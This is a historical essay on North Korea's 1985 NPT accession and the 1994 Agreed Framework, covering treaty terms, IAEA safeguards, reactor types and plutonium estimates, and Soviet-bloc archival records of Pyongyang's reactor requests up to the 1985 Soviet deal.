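# North Korea's 1985 entry into the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1994 Agreed Framework: two attempts to buy nuclear restraint

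## The treaty, the reactors and the states involved

North Korea has twice accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for a promise of power reactors. In December 1985 it joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the 1968 agreement in which most of the world's states renounce nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union agreed to build it a nuclear power station. In October 1994 it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States and shut down the plutonium-producing plants it had built itself. A US-led consortium, KEDO (the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization), then contracted to supply two reactors of a different type. Neither supplier finished a reactor. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and exploded its first nuclear device in 2006. Estimates of its arsenal now range from more than 50 warheads, in 38 North's *Tracing Russian Linkages in North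 Korea's Expanding Nuclear Complex* (2026), to about 100, in NCNK's *Comprehensive But Not Limitless*. There is still dispute over why both bargains failed and whether better ones were available.

### What treaty members give and get

Under the NPT, states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep a separate status, and all other members give up the option of nuclear weapons in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. The text, published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, has eleven articles, four of which bear directly on North Korea.

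Under Article II, a state without nuclear weapons promises not to make them, receive them or seek help in making them. The promise covers only explosive devices, so a member may still mine uranium, run any type of reactor and separate plutonium. The treaty therefore did not forbid the plants North Korea was building in the 1980s, but it did require the country to let inspectors see them.

Article III of the treaty requires each member without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so that inspectors can check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. A state that joins late must open negotiations by the day it deposits its accession, and the agreement must be in force within eighteen months of the start of talks. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), North Korea acceded on 12 December 1985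 and its agreement entered into force on 10 April 1992. The agreement had been due by June 1987, so it was almost five years late. The treaty has no penalty for missing the deadline.

Article IV sets out the benefits of membership. Members have an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to do so must co-operate in spreading it, with due regard for poorer countries. This general duty does not require any member to supply another with a specific reactor by a specific date. Both of North Korea's bargains were therefore side deals that added a specific benefit to the treaty's general promise of co-operation.

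Article X allows a member to withdraw from the treaty if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council, and explain what the events were. The withdrawing state makes that judgement itself, and it has no obligation to return what it acquired as a member. Diplomats have discussed adding such an obligation. The International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* gives a reason to doubt that this would work: the threat of losing foreign equipment is only effective against a state that depends on it, and North Korea had built most of its programme at home.

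### Safeguards on one reactor, safeguards on everything

North Korea had dealt with inspectors before 1985, but on much narrower terms. *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea* (Carlson 2020) distinguishes item-specific safeguards, which apply only to the materials and facilities listed in an agreement, from the comprehensive safeguards that the NPT requires.

North Korea's first safeguards agreement was item-specific. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 20 July 1977* (1977) covers one Soviet-supplied research reactor, the IRT, along with its Soviet fuel and any material produced in the reactor or from that fuel. (The agency's later fact sheet adds a critical assembly, a very low-power test rig.) The agreement gave inspectors no right to enter a second reactor that North Korea began building on the same site in about 1979, using its own uranium.

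A comprehensive agreement covers all nuclear material in the country, present and future. The state first declares what it has. Inspectors then check whether the declaration is correct and complete, and Carlson stresses that the IAEA has the right and the obligation to look for material the state left out. So, at least on paper, joining the treaty exposed North Korea to much more scrutiny than it had accepted in 1977.

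Carlson also describes arrangements negotiated for a single situation. The monitoring of the 1994 freeze was one such arrangement, under which inspectors watched five named facilities and could not search the rest of the country. When North Korea left the NPT, its comprehensive agreement lapsed. In Carlson's view, the 1977 agreement should legally have come back into force then, but it has stayed dormant.

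### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear weapon needs a core of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. North Korea can produce both at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site (The New Indian Express, *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility, IAEA chief says*, 2026).

The uranium route relies on enrichment. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238 and less than 1 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in long chains of centrifuges called cascades. A few per cent is enough for most power reactors, while weapons typically use around 90 per cent. The same kind of centrifuge can enrich uranium to either level, and no reactor is needed.

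Enrichment plants are also hard to recognise from outside. The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009. It identified a second enrichment building at Yongbyon by comparing satellite images with state media photographs of a visit by Kim Jong Un, the country's leader, in June 2026. According to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA: North Korea builds new uranium enrichment facility at Yongbyon* (2026), the building has room for up to 28 cascades.

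A reactor makes plutonium when some of the uranium-238 in its fuel absorbs neutrons. Operators take out the used fuel, let it cool in a pond for months or longer, and send it to a reprocessing plant, which dissolves it and separates the plutonium chemically. The longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more plutonium-240 builds up, and bomb designers want little of that isotope. Satellites can spot a reactor far more easily than a hall of centrifuges, and US intelligence found North Korea's reactor while it was still under construction.

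### Why the type of reactor matters

The reactor that American analysts found uses graphite to slow its neutrons and carbon dioxide gas to carry away the heat. Some historical papers mistakenly call it an RBMK, the Soviet design used at Chernobyl, which also uses graphite but is cooled by water. Yongbyon's reactor resembles the British "magnox" type of the 1950s, built to make plutonium for weapons as well as electricity.

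This design suited North Korea for several reasons. It runs on natural uranium, which the country mines, so it needs neither enrichment nor a foreign fuel supplier. The designs were largely unclassified. In *North Korean Plutonium Production*, Albright (1994) thought the North could build such reactors without significant foreign help, but his own institute's *Introduction to Reactors and Fuel Cycle* (ISIS, 2014) says North Korea "acquired many goods abroad" for the reactor and its supporting plants. The design also gave North Korea an excuse to reprocess the fuel. The fuel's magnesium-alloy casing corrodes in moisture and the uranium metal inside can catch fire in air, so operators of this type of reactor normally reprocess, whether or not they want a bomb.

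A light-water reactor, the type that KEDO promised, uses ordinary water both to slow neutrons and to remove heat. It needs enriched fuel, which North Korea would have had to import in the 1990s, and a supplier who objected to its behaviour could have stopped sending it. The used fuel is also harder to reprocess. The Nautilus Institute's *Solving the North Korean Nuclear Puzzle* points out that Britain and France struggled with it even after years of practice on gas-graphite fuel.

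### How much plutonium the reactors could make

The output of the small reactor follows from its heat. Producing one megawatt of heat for one day takes the fission of about a gram of uranium, and in a gas-graphite reactor nearly as much plutonium forms alongside. Albright uses a factor of 0.9 grams per megawatt-day for weapons-grade material, which gives:

plutonium in kilograms per year = P × C × 365 × 0.0009

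P is the reactor's heat output in megawatts, and C is the heat it produces over the year as a share of what it would produce running constantly at full power. A 25-megawatt reactor that runs 300 days a year produces 25 × 300 × 0.9 grams, or 6.75 kilograms, of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb.

The figure is close to the most the reactor could produce. Albright thought it could probably manage no more than 80 per cent of full-time operation, which would yield 6.6 kilograms of plutonium a year. At 60 per cent, near the historical average for commercial gas-graphite reactors, it would make about 5. *Estimating Potential Tritium and Plutonium Production* (2024) puts the output at up to 6 kilograms. The amount of plutonium needed for each weapon is also uncertain. Albright's 1994 totals imply about 5 kilograms, while ISIS in 2014 allowed for 2 to 5, so a good year might have supplied enough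 for as many as three weapons.

North Korea calls this a 5-megawatt reactor, but that is its electrical rating, and its heat output is about five times larger. Mansourov's *The Origins, Evolution, and Current Politics of the North Korean Nuclear Program* (1995) lists the electrical figures as if they were heat. Anyone who put his number into the formula would get 1.35 kilograms and wrongly conclude that the reactor hardly mattered.

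The unfinished reactors worried Washington more. By the same formula, the 50-megawatt (electric) reactor under construction next door could have made 40 to 53 kilograms a year, enough for eight to ten weapons. The Nautilus Institute's *Setting the Record Straight about Plutonium Production in North Korea* puts the combined potential, including the largest reactor, at Taechon, at 210 to 280 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year. This may be somewhat high, since Albright expected North Korea to run the Taechon reactor for electricity, which yields less plutonium, and of lower quality.

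The Nautilus Institute estimates that the two light-water reactors promised to North Korea could have produced enough plutonium for 60 to 65 crude weapons a year, at 8 kilograms each. The three graphite reactors would have produced enough for between 42 and 56, at 5 kilograms of better material each. Judged only by the number of bombs, the replacement reactors look slightly worse. The case for them depends on the imported fuel, the difficulty of reprocessing and the lower quality of the plutonium.

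The list of main facilities below draws on Carlson and the IAEA, and on ExchangeMonitor and AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026) for the latest developments. All are at Yongbyon except the Taechon reactor and an enrichment plant at Kangson, just outside Pyongyang.

| Facility | Purpose | History |
|---|---|---|
| IRT research reactor | Research, isotopes | Soviet-supplied, 1960s; ran under safeguards during the 1994–2002 freeze |
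| Fuel fabrication plant | Turns uranium concentrate into metal fuel rods | Part of the freeze; later housed centrifuges |
| 5 MW (electric) reactor | Plutonium, a little electricity | Started 1986; part of the freeze; probably still running in November 2026 |
| Radiochemical Laboratory | Reprocessing | Construction began about 1987; part of the freeze |
| 50 MW (electric) reactor | Plutonium, electricity | Part of the freeze; never completed |
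| 200 MW (electric) reactor, Taechon | Electricity, possibly plutonium | Part of the freeze; never completed |
| Enrichment plants, Yongbyon and Kangson | Enriched uranium | Yongbyon's first plant appeared after the freeze; a second plant there and an extension to the first in 2026 |
| Experimental light-water reactor | Electricity; could also make plutonium | Home-built after the freeze; operating since April 2026 |

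### What each state wanted

North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that its three graphite reactors were for electricity. It did need more power. The country has coal, rivers and uranium but depends on imported oil, and its power shortage became severe in the 1990s after cheap Soviet supplies ended. But the one reactor it had finished could power a small town at best. All three together would have generated about 255 megawatts, against roughly 2,000 for the two light-water reactors in the 1994 deal, so a government that wanted only electricity should have accepted the trade readily.

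It is harder to say whether electricity was the main goal. Mansourov, who had served in the Soviet embassy in Pyongyang, says the North decided to develop nuclear weapons in the late 1970s, after it learned of a secret South Korean weapons effort. The International Peace Institute reports that experts disagree about whether weapons work began in the 1970s or considerably later, and that the leadership may have decided gradually while it kept its options open. The historian Balazs Szalontai, whose work is introduced in the Wilson Center's *CWIHP publishes Working Paper #53*, sees a long chain reaction in which the nuclear policies of both allies and opponents drove the North's.

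The other governments had their own aims, which conflicted. Moscow had trained North Korea's first nuclear scientists and had defended the NPT from the beginning, so it wanted its ally inside the treaty. By the early 1990s it also wanted good relations with South Korea. Radchenko (2015), in *Russia's Policy in the Run-Up to the First North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, attributes much of this change to South Korea's growing economic weight. Beijing was also building closer relations with Seoul, but it had been the North's treaty ally since 1961 and feared a war or a collapse on its border at least as much as a North Korean bomb.

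South Korea had given up its own weapons programme under American pressure in the 1970s. Its capital lies within range of the North's artillery, so it had the most to lose if diplomacy failed, but it also resented deals that the United States negotiated without it. Japan had no nuclear weapons either and relied on American protection against North Korea, whose missiles could soon reach it. The United States had troops in South Korea, and until 1991 nuclear weapons as well. It wanted to protect its two allies and keep either of them from seeking a bomb, and it worried about the precedent if a treaty member built one without facing consequences. In March 2026 the three governments were still calling for the North's "complete denuclearization" (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, *Trilateral Statement delivered by the United States*, 2026).

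## North Korea's refused requests for reactors, 1967–1983

North Korea was asking its communist allies for nuclear help long before it joined the NPT. From 1967 it asked for a full-size nuclear power station, but for the next sixteen years none of them would build one. Most of the evidence comes from the allies' files. *North Korea's Efforts to Acquire Nuclear Technology and Nuclear Weapons* (2006), by Szalontai and Radchenko, contains 53 translated documents, mainly reports by Hungarian diplomats and diary entries by the Soviet ambassador in Pyongyang.

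These diplomats rarely witnessed what they reported. In a typical report, a Hungarian repeats what a Soviet or East German colleague heard from a North Korean official. North Korea has never opened its own archives. The files are therefore good evidence of what the country asked for and the answers it got, but poor evidence of what Kim Il Sung, its founding leader, meant to do with a reactor.

### The talks of 1962–63

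In 1959 the Soviet Union agreed to help North Korea set up a nuclear research centre. Work on the centre's small reactor was only just starting when the two governments fell out, and by late 1962 North Korea was siding with China in its quarrel with Moscow. The Soviet ambassador, Vasily Moskovsky, recorded what North Koreans told him and his colleagues about nuclear weapons.

In August 1962 Moskovsky briefed the foreign minister, Pak Song-ch'ol, on a Soviet proposal to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Pak asked who could impose such a treaty on countries that might already be working on a bomb. The Americans had a large stockpile, he said, and "we are to be forbidden even to think about" making a bomb. Radchenko, who wrote the part of the paper on these years, thinks "we" clearly included North Korea. The diary entry is more ambiguous, because Pak had just defended China's bomb project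 and complained about the American hold on Taiwan and South Vietnam as well as South Korea. He may have meant the Asian communist states as a group.

Junior North Koreans spoke more bluntly. In April 1963 a colonel told the Czechoslovak ambassador that things would be "better and quieter" if Moscow simply gave its missiles to North Korea and China. That October a North Korean engineer who had studied in the Soviet Union asked a Soviet uranium specialist whether North Korea could build an atomic bomb. When the specialist said the economy could not cope, the engineer replied that the workers would do it unpaid for several years.

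At this point the Soviets worried more about China. Soviet specialists told Moskovsky that North Korea's uranium ore was poor and expensive to process, yet the Koreans insisted on mining far more than one research reactor could use. The specialists guessed that the surplus would go to China. The East German ambassador also assumed that North Koreans were acting on Chinese instructions when they asked about getting information on nuclear weapons from German universities. Moskovsky concluded that the Soviet Union should stop sending specialists, but Moscow kept them there with orders to say as little as possible. In Radchenko's view, it did so because withdrawing them would have pushed Kim closer to Beijing, and nuclear aid was something China could not match.

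The Soviets and North Koreans were suspicious of each other. In 1963 North Korean officials fingerprinted the Soviet technicians at the reactor site and made them fill in a 72-question form, including the addresses of their relatives and friends.

Kim himself sounded moderate in September 1962, when he told visiting East Germans that everyone needed patience and that his country did not need a war. But the officials escorting them argued for striking the imperialists first. The East German ambassador could not tell whether these officials disagreed with Kim or were playing assigned roles to confuse their guests. Kim's messages in Chinese files are similarly puzzling. According to the Taipei Times (2008), citing the South Korean news agency Yonhap, Kim wrote to the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai in 1964 that he wished to rid the world of nuclear weapons. The next year he congratulated China on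 its atomic tests and defended them as protection against American threats.

### The requests of 1967

The research reactor, supplied by the Soviets, started up in 1965. In February 1967 a delegation led by the first deputy premier went to Moscow and asked for a nuclear power plant, and the Soviets refused. István Kádas, the Hungarian ambassador in Pyongyang, reported this in a single sentence. He added that the Soviets had hardly any data on how the research reactor was operating.

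The timing was probably due partly to the spread of nuclear power in Eastern Europe. In 1966 East Germany completed its first nuclear power plant and Moscow signed agreements to build others in Hungary and Bulgaria. In December 1967 three North Korean nuclear officials spent nine days in East Germany, where they asked for equipment for a power plant, advice on running one, training places and a research agreement. Kádas (1968), in *Negotiations of the Korean nuclear delegation in the GDR*, also lists more unusual requests, including "some confidential equipment" for nuclear physics and microfilms of Western journal articles. The East Germans were friendly but said they could go no further without Soviet approval. North Korean experts had made similar trips to Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union.

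So North Korea could not bypass Moscow by turning to Soviet allies. It also weakened its own case by opposing the NPT. In 1969 Soviet officials told a Hungarian ambassador that they had tried to win the North Koreans over by asking whether they would like Japan to have the bomb. The North Koreans agreed that Japan should not have it, but would not accept non-proliferation as a general principle.

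### Threats and trade talks, 1975–77

The oil crisis of 1973–74 made nuclear power more attractive to both Koreas, and the South was already building its first plant. The North also sought talks with the United States. Sigal's *DPRK (North Korea) Chronology for 1967–2000* reproduces a March 1974 letter in which North Korea's parliament proposed a peace agreement to Washington. Kim complained that summer that nobody had replied. In August a Romanian envoy brought President Ford a North Korean offer of secret contacts, and Ford was non-committal.

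In April 1975, as South Vietnam was collapsing, Kim travelled to Beijing and declared that in a war the North could lose only the ceasefire line and might gain unification. The Wilson Center's *East German Documents on Kim Il Sung's April 1975 Trip to Beijing* contains reports by East German diplomats who believed he wanted Chinese support for a militant strategy against the South. China turned him down because it did not want to spoil its new relationship with the United States. In June, Kim told Bulgaria's leader that the story of an attack plan was an enemy rumour. The Chinese minutes that might settle the matter are still secret.

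North Korean officials also began to hint that China might give them tactical nuclear weapons. A deputy defence minister alluded to this in June 1975 in front of Hungarian officers on holiday in the country. The Hungarian embassy had heard an earlier version in 1973, after the Vietnamese ambassador told the East German ambassador, who repeated it to other diplomats at a shooting party. Szalontai thinks China most likely never meant to deliver any.

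At trade talks in Moscow in January and February 1976, North Korea asked again for a power plant. The Soviets suggested coming back to the request in the next five-year plan. According to the Soviet account, Kong Chin-t'ae, the deputy premier who led the delegation, was "extremely aggressive" and at times insulting. He threatened to suspend economic relations unless Moscow made allowances for North Korea's position on the front line. Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin told him that the Soviet Union did not accept ultimatums, after which Kong calmed down and signed.

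On 13 February 1976 two North Korean diplomats in Budapest, a third secretary and a deputy military attaché, told a Hungarian official that their country already had nuclear warheads. They said it had built them without help and had aimed missiles at Seoul, Tokyo, Nagasaki and Okinawa. The claim was false, because North Korea had no way to get enough plutonium until it started its own reactor ten years later. Szalontai finds no sign that the Hungarians believed it. But they routinely passed such news to Moscow, and he suspects the two diplomats were counting on them to do so.

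Szalontai reads the claim and the bad manners as parts of one campaign, in which North Korea used the nuclear issue to create a war scare and make the great powers pay attention to Korea. In April 1976, two North Korean tanks spent four hours in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. In August, North Korean soldiers killed two American officers there, just as the Non-Aligned Movement was meeting and North Korea was getting the Korean question onto the United Nations agenda. By October, the crisis was over, and the power plant had disappeared from the list of urgent requests that North Korea's trade minister took to Moscow.

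This is plausible for the warhead claim, which had no obvious practical purpose, but less convincing for the reactor request. The same request appears in a February 1976 letter to Kosygin, alongside an extension to a coal-fired power station and parts for a steelworks, which looks like an ordinary list of industrial needs. North Korea's economy was in serious trouble at the time, which alone could explain an angry negotiator. The Soviets had also said they would not discuss the plant before the 1980s, which is reason enough to leave it off a list of urgent items.

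North Korea renewed the request in January 1977, when Pak Song-ch'ol, by then premier, visited Moscow. A few days earlier, the Hungarian embassy there had reported that North Korea wanted the plant "for reasons of prestige". Historians often quote this phrase, but it is Soviet officials' explanation of the request rather than North Korea's own. Better evidence of the motive comes from February 1985, when a later premier told a Soviet delegation that the plant should offset South Korea's and raise his country's economic standing abroad.

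While Pak was in Moscow, his government issued a declaration on Korea that, according to Szalontai, publicly hinted at nuclear arms. Szalontai's source is a conversation in which a Czechoslovak diplomat said his embassy saw a veiled reference to nuclear weapons in the text. A Hungarian diplomat replied that he had noticed nothing fundamentally new in it.

The threats had some success in getting attention. After Kim's Beijing speech, the US defence secretary publicly acknowledged that there were American nuclear weapons in South Korea. In August 1977 North Korea declared a 50-mile military zone off its coasts, and the next month President Carter brought this up with the Soviet foreign minister. But the threats did not help North Korea get a reactor, because each one gave Moscow another reason to refuse. North Korea seems to have understood this. In September 1977, when it wanted Soviet help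 in getting American troops out of the South, its negotiators dropped their request for the power plant and behaved so well that the Soviets remarked on it.

### The refusals of 1979–83

In February 1979 North Korea asked Czechoslovakia for a 440-megawatt nuclear power plant and uranium-mining equipment. In March 1981 its premier, Yi Chong-ok, raised the subject in Moscow during a Communist Party congress. The Soviets noted that his delegation behaved correctly, but gave him nothing. The Soviet premier called the request complicated and a matter for long-term planning. He also explained that East European customers contributed to the cost of their plants, and the North Koreans had no real answer to that.

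A month later the Hungarian ambassador reported on a North Korean delegation that had been trying to place students abroad. It asked Czechoslovakia to take 37 postgraduates at North Korea's expense, in subjects that included nuclear physics, isotope separation, enrichment facilities and reactor electronics, much of it secret. The Czechoslovaks said they could take nobody that year. East Germany, which was asked to take 17 postgraduates and 41 trainees, also declined to take the postgraduates so soon and privately worried about the same thing.

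In March 1983 the head of North Korea's atomic energy commission asked whether Hungary would train operators at its new plant at Paks. He said his country would soon begin building its first nuclear power plant. The Hungarian foreign ministry advised referring him to the Soviets, who had designed Paks and supplied most of its machinery.

### Why Moscow refused

The Soviets gave North Korea practical reasons for refusing. In June 1976 they said that their factories were already committed to other orders. This was probably at least partly true, as they were building reactors across Eastern Europe. North Korea was also an unreliable trading partner. In 1976 it delivered goods worth 90 million roubles out of a promised 216 million.

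But a Soviet diplomat told a Hungarian colleague that the refusal earlier that year was due mainly to "military considerations" and the size of the investment. The first phrase, which the Hungarian report does not explain, could refer to a bomb programme or simply to the risk of putting an expensive reactor in a likely war zone.

Other documents make the first meaning plausible. The Soviets supplied their East European allies with light-water reactors and fuel, and kept control of the whole fuel cycle. In North Korea, they struggled to get information about even one small research reactor. They also had no way to make Kim comply, because he could turn to China whenever Moscow pressed him. South Korea, which was also interested in a bomb in the 1970s, depended on American troops and had no other ally to turn to.

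The Soviets were also afraid that Kim would start another war and drag them into it. By November 1967 their foreign ministry had decided that the North was causing most of the incidents along the demilitarised zone, and Moscow was limiting its military aid to defensive weapons. Kim also seemed relaxed about nuclear war, which probably added to Soviet fears. In early 1963 he had told Moskovsky that Korea's mountains would absorb much of an atomic attack. A political officer at the war museum in Pyongyang told a Hungarian diplomat that the country's caverns could withstand a hydrogen bomb. Clemens (2010), in *North Korea's Quest for Nuclear Weapons*, finds the same anxiety in several communist capitals, where officials thought that a nuclear-armed North Korea might blackmail its own partners.

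It is tempting to add the NPT to this list, but Moscow's treatment of other friendly states suggests that the treaty was not decisive. Szalontai makes the comparison:

| Country | Attitude to the NPT | Relationship with Moscow | Soviet response |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Opposed | Uncooperative, outside Soviet control | Refused from 1967 to 1981 |
| Romania | Ratified in 1970 | Independent-minded | No plant until a contract in 1982 |
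| Vietnam | Joined in 1982 | An ally, but technologically less developed | Refused in 1983 |
| Cuba | Refused to join | Loyal and fairly controllable | Agreed in 1976 to build two reactors |

Moscow promised reactors to Cuba, which stayed outside the NPT. Romania ratified the treaty and then waited twelve years for a contract, and Moscow turned Vietnam down the year after Vietnam joined. Szalontai thinks loyalty and technical development counted for at least as much as a country's position on the treaty. Four countries are too few to separate these factors properly, and the treaty did matter in some cases. Cuba was an exception to a rule that Moscow applied to others. In 1975 the Soviet delegate at a meeting of socialist countries wanted only treaty members to receive technical assistance, and in 1978 the Soviets said they would not fuel a research reactor that Hungary planned to build in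 Algeria until Algeria signed.

Romania's experience also suggests that the Soviets reconsidered when a customer had another supplier. Romania began building a plant with Canadian help in 1980, and in 1982 the Soviets offered a plant of their own. North Korea had no Western supplier to use as leverage with the Soviets.

### Electricity, prestige or a bomb

Historians have used the same files to support different accounts of what North Korea wanted. Those who think it wanted a bomb often cite a Hungarian report of February 1979, in which the ambassador, Ferenc Szabó, wrote that North Korea was asking for nuclear plants with the "hidden intention" of becoming able to produce an atomic bomb later. Most of the report is about electricity. Szabó calculated that South Korea would have about three times the North's generating output by 1986, and he thought the North was trying to catch up. He mentions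 the bomb in the last clause and gives no source for the claim.

The report on the students in 1981 is better evidence, though not proof. The ambassador who wrote it pointed out that North Korea had no industry that could employ people trained in these fields, and asked what they were going to do. A country that only wanted to buy a finished power station would not need specialists in isotope separation, but one that wanted to make its own reactor fuel might.

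Szalontai puts more weight on the graphite-moderated reactor North Korea eventually built itself, and on officials' statements that the country wanted or had nuclear weapons. The statements are hard to use as evidence because he also argues that the most dramatic ones were bluffs. He acknowledges that the choice of reactor has an innocent explanation too. North Korea could fuel this type alone, and the Soviets would probably not have supplied fuel for a reactor built without their approval.

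The best argument that North Korea wanted more than a bomb is that it spent sixteen years asking for light-water reactors, which would have come with Soviet fuel and supervision. Szalontai also cites the historian Bruce Cumings, who noted that North Korea was slow to produce plutonium and built its reactor above ground, though it put many important military sites underground. That argument is weaker because the reactor began running only in 1986, so its use is little evidence of what Kim wanted in 1967.

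Radchenko is the most confident that North Korea wanted nuclear weapons early on. He writes that Kim "was determined to have his own A-bomb" in the 1960s, even though the country could not yet build one. His documents cover little more than a year and consist of remarks that a hostile ambassador recorded from a foreign minister, a colonel, an engineer and a few others. Radchenko himself says the Soviets could not tell whether such people spoke for the leadership.

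The historian Donghyun Woo, in *Peaceful origins of North Korea's nuclear programme in the Cold War period*, disputes this approach. Using North Korean publications and Soviet economic files from 1945 to 1965, he found that the government hoped nuclear technology would help its industry and lost interest when it saw the cost. In the 1961–67 plan, the research reactor came after a long list of power stations and factories. In April 1962 North Korean officials asked to postpone some reactor equipment because they were short of foreign currency, and in May they wanted to move delivery from 1963 to 1965. At the building site, geologists dug a well more than eight metres deep by hand because they had no drilling rig.

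This is good evidence that the reactor was a low priority in the early 1960s. It does not rule out an interest in weapons, which would be unlikely to appear in newspapers or Soviet engineers' reports, and Woo accepts that the origins of the weapons programme remain hidden. His account stops two years before the first refused request for a power plant. He says North Korean scientists did not discuss nuclear power generation until after 1980, which is hard to reconcile with the repeated requests for power stations that he mentions.

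Szalontai's own conclusion lies between the two. He thinks Kim wanted a programme that would generate electricity and prestige and could also produce weapons. This view best fits the evidence from the late 1970s and early 1980s, when North Korea pressed for light-water reactors, sought training in enrichment and started on a graphite reactor within a few years. Its weakness is that almost anything North Korea did would fit it. It also gives no date for a decision to build a bomb, though there may not have been a single decision.

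Other writers have concentrated on why Kim might have wanted weapons. Litwak and Weathersby (2005), in *The Kims' Obsession*, point to a drive to preserve the regime. Jo (2024), in *Security Dilemma's Shadow*, explains the programme of the 1950s and 1960s through the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make its rivals feel less safe. Some of the disagreement comes from loose wording. When the Wilson Center released a batch of these documents in 2005, the American broadcaster VOA reported that Weathersby saw ample evidence of a decades-long attempt to get nuclear weapons, but in the remarks it quoted she spoke of attempts to acquire nuclear technology. Clemens considers the interest in technology certain and the interest in weapons probable.

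Clemens argues that being refused outside support strengthened the case for self-reliance and pushed North Korea towards an independent nuclear policy. By the early 1980s it was building its own reactor, over which Moscow had no control. Szalontai suggests that the Soviets may have noticed this and decided that they would have more influence over the programme by supplying it than by continuing to refuse.

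## The 1985 exchange of treaty membership for Soviet reactors

Moscow's sixteen years of refusals ended after Kim Il Sung made his first official visit to the Soviet Union in 23 years, in May 1984, and asked for a long list of economic aid, including a nuclear power station. In December 1985 North Korea joined the NPT, and about two weeks later the Soviet Union signed an agreement to build the station. The documents suggest that Moscow had decided to help long before North Korea joined, but probably refused to sign until it did. That is a looser arrangement than the simple trade historians usually describe.

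### Kim's visit and the thaw

Kim and his Soviet hosts described the result of the visit differently. On 30 May he told Erich Honecker, the East German leader, that he had "made agreements" in Moscow to build nuclear power plants, according to the *Stenographic Record of Conversation between Erich Honecker and Kim Il Sung* (1984). Two days later the Soviet ambassador in Warsaw briefed the Polish foreign minister, whose report says only that both sides had agreed to continue talks on a plant (Olszowski, 1984).

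The Soviet version is probably more accurate, since Kim was asking Honecker for help with mining and automation and had reason to sound successful. But if the talks were to "continue", they must have started before Kim arrived.

Kim told Honecker that once the nuclear plants were finished, North Korea would certainly be able to generate 100 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. Even the largest version of the Soviet project, with four 440-megawatt reactors running nonstop, would have produced only about 15 billion a year. Kim thought rivers could supply 70 billion.

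According to the *Memorandum of Conversation between Erich Honecker and Kim Il Sung* (1984), from the following day, Kim told the Chinese party leader, Hu Yaobang, that he would ask Moscow about a nuclear power plant. Hu liked the idea because it would be better than buying one from a capitalist country. It is unclear which country the plant was for. Kim may have been asking on China's behalf, since he had just been talking about Soviet help for Chinese factories and North Korea had no capitalist supplier.

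Bullychev (2005), a senior Russian researcher using a pen name, says in *Response to "Light Water Reactors at the Six Party Talks"* that the request at first amazed Moscow. Officials wondered whether Kim wanted prestige or a bomb, whether his engineers could run the plant safely and how he would repay the credit. They approved the request after he came to the Kremlin and persuaded them that his country needed its own source of power. This account appeared twenty years later in an essay urging Russia to revive the project, so it may make the decision sound more sympathetic than it was.

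Both sides also had broader reasons for the thaw. Szalontai thinks Moscow wanted a reconciliation because it was increasingly isolated and under American pressure. The CIA memorandum *North Korea-USSR* (March 1986) concentrates on North Korea's reasons. South Korea was pulling ahead economically and was about to receive American F-16 fighters. China was reforming its economy, trading with the South and moving closer to Washington.

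Each side soon got something it wanted. From December 1984, North Korea let Soviet aircraft cross its airspace to collect intelligence on American, South Korean and Chinese forces. Between May and August 1985, Moscow delivered 26 MiG-23s, the first fairly modern fighters North Korea had received in over 20 years. Soviet military aid rose from 321 million roubles in 1981–85 to 1,613 million in 1986–90, according to a Soviet memorandum cited by Radchenko.

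But Moscow had not gained control over its ally. During the visit, Soviet leaders complained about Kim's support for the opponents of Cambodia's Vietnamese-backed government. Kim, in turn, defended China to them. The CIA noted that Moscow was still reluctant to endorse Kim's son as his successor.

### The terms of February 1985

From 4 to 12 February 1985, a delegation from Gosplan, the Soviet state planning agency, held talks in Pyongyang about the plant. The best record of the terms is a report of 9 March by the Embassy of Hungary in North Korea (1985). Its information came from a first secretary at the Soviet embassy, so it gives the Soviet version of the talks. He said the two sides had practically reached a preliminary agreement, "on the basis of a previous unspecified agreement".

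| Subject | Position after the February talks |
|---|---|
| Cost | Soviet credit of $2 billion, with North Korea contributing the same amount |
| Interest | North Korea wanted 2 per cent, as on earlier credit; Moscow proposed 4 to 6 |
| Construction time | North Korea wanted 5 years; Soviet experts estimated 10 to 12 |
| Site | Six candidates, with the Hamhung area on the east coast the most likely; selection could take two years |
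| Building work | Soviet experts to build the reactor and its main systems, North Korea the rest |
| Operation | Under Soviet guidance for the first five years |
| Fuel | Enriched uranium from the Soviet Union "for a certain time" |
| Inspection | North Korea accepted IAEA standards and inspections for the plant |

The dispute over interest involved a lot of money for a country that had just asked to postpone its debt payments. On a $2 billion loan, North Korea would have paid $40 million a year in interest at the rate it wanted, and $80–120 million under the Soviet proposal.

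American analysts seem not to have known about these figures. In March 1986 the CIA wrote that the Soviets had not provided large credits and were unwilling to offer a big financial package. It estimated that the projects Kim had requested in 1984 would cost about $1.2 billion, well below the credit under discussion for the nuclear plant alone. The CIA may have been right that Moscow had not yet committed the money, because the Hungarian report says the Soviets were "supposed to" give the credit.

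The timetable was a bigger problem. If choosing a site took two years and building began after that, the plant would start up between 1997 and 1999 under the Soviet estimate. Under North Korea's own estimate, it would have been running by about 1992.

The fuel terms gave Moscow influence over the plant for as long as North Korea needed Soviet uranium. The phrase "for a certain time" suggests that North Korea expected this dependence to end, perhaps by sending its own ore abroad for enrichment or by learning to enrich it at home. The Soviets promised to help speed up North Korea's search for uranium. Any ore found could also have fuelled the reactor that North Korea was building for itself at Yongbyon.

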